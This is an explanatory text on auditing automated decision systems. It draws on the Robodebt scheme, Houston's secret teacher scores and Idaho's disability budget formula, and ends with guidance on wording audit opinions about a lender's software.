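The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) describes how Robodebt used an explicit rule to claim money back from people who had received welfare payments. Australian law bases these payments on what a person actually earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, had long compared people's declared income with tax records. Staff examined about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand and asked employers for details when they couldn't resolve a mismatch themselves. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible.

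The department told people to explain any mismatch online. If someone didn't respond, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had reported, often a whole year. Whenever the average was high enough to reduce the person's benefit, the software treated the difference as a debt.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in a year by working for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, and properly claims benefits in the other 13. Averaging the income over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those with no income. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. The software would then calculate an overpayment of A$450 for each fortnight without work, or A$5,850 in all, even though the person owes nothing. The department also added a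 10 per cent penalty to debts, which would be another A$585.

A rule trace for this debt would contain no arithmetic errors. The annual income is right, and an auditor who repeated the calculation would also get A$5,850. The mistake is the assumption that the income arrived in equal parts, and an auditor could find it only by comparing the rule with the law.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, made that comparison and warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A February 2015 briefing to two ministers said that the law would have to change. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no new legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

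The scheme began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016, when the department started sending 20,000 notices a week. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts that relied on averaging, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months.

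The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, then examined the software's business rules and concluded in April 2017 that they "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". The Department of Social Services had supplied new legal advice that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no law. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning but falsely claimed that the scheme had since changed. The Royal Commission found this claim unconvincing even on its face, so the deception doesn't fully excuse the Ombudsman's conclusion. Ministers later cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

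Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won, because averaging alone could not prove what they had earned. The department did what the tribunal ordered in each case but kept using the rule. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018, a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it. When a recipient named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling.

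In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised against averaging. On 19 November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone, about five years after the first legal warning and 15 months after the draft advice. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) puts the eventual cost at A$2.4 billion, after a further settlement in 2025.

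The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four and referred no one for prosecution, partly because criminal courts could not admit key statements from its own investigation. Both findings are about what officials told other officials, not about who was responsible for writing the averaging rule.

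### Whether an appeal reaches the rule

Robodebt's appeals corrected individual debts for years without changing the rule that produced them. An auditor can check whether a lender has the same problem by following successful appeals forward:

1. List the past year's successful appeals and group them by the fault that caused each refusal.
2. For each fault, find out who learned of it and whether that person could change the rule, the model's instructions or the data.
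3. Search for other refusals with the same fault, including those of people who never appealed.
4. Check whether the lender corrected those cases, and how long it took.

Suppose 40 applicants won appeals, 12 of them because the software had left a regular bonus out of their income. The auditor searches the stored letters of other refused applicants and finds 300 applicants affected by the same error. If the lender approved the 12 and did nothing about the 300, its appeals process corrects only individual cases. The auditor should also count the complaints that the lender settled just before a ruling, since an organisation can protect a bad rule by settling every case that could overturn it.

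The other cases are easiest to correct in the structured-data design, because the lender can change the rule and rerun it on all the stored figures. In the generated-answer design, the lender can only change the model's instructions or replace the model, and would then have to test whether the change removed the fault.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations that an auditor could adapt as criteria. The department should have a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues, and the tribunal's successor should publish such decisions. Within three months of receiving draft legal advice, officials should have it finalised or record why they did not. The Commission also proposed that a body have the power to audit automated decisions and that business rules be released for independent experts to examine.

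Carney argues that Australia's reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual decisions but have neglected harm that affects many people at once. An individual right of appeal also depends on people knowing that software made a mistake. An auditor who looks only at appeals will miss faults that applicants could not have noticed, such as a model misreading a letter when the applicant did not know a model was used to process it.

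### Houston's secret scores

In some disputes, access to the formula has decided the outcome. From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly with scores from a private company, SAS, whose software compared the growth in students' test results with the state average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of teachers it rated ineffective. A score below −2 put a teacher in the lowest category, although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between −1.99 and −2.01.

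SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the district did not check the scores or hire anyone to check them. The teachers' expert had much more access to the code than any teacher but still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district also told teachers that it could not recalculate one person's score without paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change all the other scores.

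The court held that teachers had "no meaningful way" to make sure their scores were correct, and allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. SAS could keep its secrets, but the district could not use them to end teachers' employment. The court wrote that the proper remedy in such a case was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

The teachers lost their other claims, including the argument that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. The court accepted that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", so it never decided whether the scores measured teaching well or whether SAS had calculated them correctly.

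The district settled before trial. It agreed to stop using the system and pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### Idaho's disability budgets

In Idaho, disclosure let the plaintiffs show what was wrong with the formula. The state sets an annual care budget for each adult with developmental disabilities who lives outside an institution. An assessor ticks boxes about the person's needs, and software adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each answer. For one woman, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments.

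Many budgets fell after the state changed the formula in 2011, and participants sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. According to the ACLU of Idaho, which has challenged the system in the case, the state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. It had to disclose the formula early in the litigation.

The plaintiffs could then examine the data behind the dollar amounts. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) reports that the state had started with 3,512 records, but its statistical software could use only 733. Some of the discarded records were plainly wrong, including one with a budget of $24 million. The state had never checked how many people received too little, although its staff estimated that the formula gave 10 or 15 per cent of participants too small a budget. Before the state abolished reviews by hand, staff had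 raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered. People probably asked for reconsideration when their budgets looked too low, so the error rate for all budgets would be lower.

The remaining appeal process could not make up for the formula's faults. Hearing officers could uphold a decision or send it back, but they could not change a budget. Participants could look at the booklet that assessors used to score them but could not copy it or use it at a hearing, because the publisher wanted to protect its copyright. The state did not explain how anyone could prove a scoring mistake without the booklet. Preparing an appeal could also take many hours, and almost 39 per cent of participants had no guardian to help them.

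The court ruled that the formula was unreliable enough to violate the participants' constitutional rights. It gave the state 90 days to produce plans to improve and regularly test the formula, allow the relevant parts of the booklet into hearings, and ensure that every participant had someone to help with an appeal. A settlement gave participants and the public the right to inspect and copy the methods for setting budgets.

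These victories did not quickly produce a better system. In 2023, the state asked the court to let it keep participants from seeing the manual for a possible replacement tool. A judge refused, holding that a complete ban "defies logic" (ACLU of Idaho, 2023). The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work, but Idaho still has no fair replacement, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page. An auditor who finds a faulty rule should therefore record who has to replace it and by what date.

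### Checking a rule without publishing it

Houston's teachers needed a way to check their scores, but SAS might not have had to publish its software to give them one. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Even experts struggle to predict what a program will do from reading its code. Publishing the rules for selecting which tax returns to audit could help people cheat. Someone who has read a published rule may still wonder whether officials used it in their case.

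Kroll and colleagues propose designing software to prove "procedural regularity", which means that an organisation applies an announced set of rules consistently in every case. A lender could do this with two tools from cryptography. Before deciding any applications, it publishes a commitment, which works like a digital seal on the rule file. The seal keeps the file secret but makes any later change detectable. The lender seals each applicant's data in the same way. With each decision, it issues a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone confirm that the sealed rule gives that result on the sealed data without seeing either. Alex could then be sure that the lender had not invented a special rule for one applicant, and a court could order the lender to open the seal.

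In Houston, this might have shown that SAS had run the same calculation for every teacher. It would not have revealed a wrong test score or a student linked to the wrong teacher, so teachers would still have needed to check the inputs.

The main objection is that an unjust rule can pass this test. Robodebt's software could have come with a proof that it divided every person's income by the correct number of fortnights. Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy. They argue that similar methods can verify some further requirements, such as that a credit rule ignore race, but someone first has to decide which requirements matter.

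Proof of consistent treatment is still valuable, partly because applicants can't get it from their own files. Alex has no way to discover that the lender exempts its directors' relatives from the debt limit. Requiring rules to be announced also makes them harder to hide. If the Australian government had needed to announce averaging before using it, officials would have had more trouble leaving it out of the Cabinet proposal.

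### A duty to explain without the records

European law increasingly requires organisations that use AI systems to explain the resulting decisions, and under the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment the explanation must describe the procedure actually applied. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, warn that these organisations often lack the evidence to do so. Companies that connect their software to an AI service often record what they send and what comes back, but they may have no record of the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or any later processing. Without these records, it may be impossible to tell which version and settings produced a disputed result.

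A lender can fix part of this itself, because it usually controls the prompt, the documents and the thresholds and can store them with each case. It needs the supplier for the rest. The auditor should check whether the contract requires the supplier to identify the model version, announce updates in advance, and hand over its records within a fixed time. The supplier should keep these records for at least as long as an applicant can appeal. If a small lender can't get these terms from a large AI company, it could use the model only for tasks whose results it can check independently, such as finding the sentence in a letter that states the salary. The Houston court's reasoning suggests that a public body that can't obtain the evidence should not use the system for high-stakes decisions about people's jobs.

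Regulators also doubt that a human reviewer can fill this gap. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider keeping overall accountability more important than human review. The mixed results of experiments with reviewers support these doubts.

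However, human review has worked better where reviewers could gather evidence and change the result, rather than just approve recommendations on a screen. The officers who checked files before Robodebt could obtain pay details from employers, and Idaho's staff could raise a budget after reconsidering it. Making a senior person accountable for the whole system may achieve little. Robodebt had ministers and department heads above it throughout, yet the averaging continued for years. If the lender names a senior manager as the person responsible for its software, the auditor should ask when that manager last saw the error rates and whether they have the authority to switch the software off.

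### Wording the audit opinion

The Ombudsman's 2017 conclusion was too broad for the evidence behind it. Examining business rules can show what software does, but showing that the law permits it requires legal analysis. An auditor can avoid this mistake by matching each sentence of the opinion to the test that supports it.

| Evidence | The auditor can write | The auditor cannot write on this evidence alone |
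|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | "The software applied the debt limit of 0.35 to monthly debt of $2,000 and income of $5,000. On those figures, the rule requires a refusal." | "Alex earns $5,000 a month." "The refusal was fair." |
| Citation check | "In 45 of 50 sampled refusals, the cited document was on file and supported the stated income." | "The lender relied on these documents." "It considered all the relevant evidence." |
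| Counterfactual test | "We replaced Alex's address with 60 others drawn at random from the lender's area. The software refused every version." | "The software ignores addresses." "Address affects no other applicant." |
| Outcome data | "The policy required 90 of the 100 refusals that we sampled from the debt rule's 400. The plausible range for all 400 is 83 to 94 per cent." | "Alex's refusal was correct." "The rule catches everyone it should." |

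Several tests together can support a stronger statement. If the trace is complete, payroll records confirm Alex's income, and the credit policy requires a refusal at that ratio, the auditor can write that the lender refused Alex as its policy required. These tests don't show whether the policy is lawful or sensible.

The result of a citation check needs particularly careful wording because a report can pass the check and still use its evidence badly. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, software confirmed that the model-written reports cited only evidence that the model had received. When evidence about another model's internal workings replaced notes on the policy passage, the reports had more than twice as many citations, but reviewers' scores for how well they tied their claims to the passage fell from 4.52 to 3.25 out of 5. It would have been true to say that every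 citation in these reports referred to a real item in the file, but often false to say that the evidence supported the findings.

The opinion should also state what the auditor could not test. If the supplier withheld the model's version records, the auditor might write, "We could not establish which model read the letters, so we give no opinion on its accuracy." Writing "We found no errors in the model's readings" would wrongly suggest that the auditor had tested them.

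Findings about accountability can be just as specific: "The lender reversed 12 refusals because the software had left out regular bonuses. It has not corrected the software or reviewed 300 other refusals with the same fault, and it could not name anyone with the authority to do so."

In 2017, the Ombudsman had the business rules and the 2014 legal advice. A conclusion based only on this evidence might have read: "The software treats people as having earned the same amount every fortnight. We have not established that the law allows this, and the government's own lawyers have advised that it may not."
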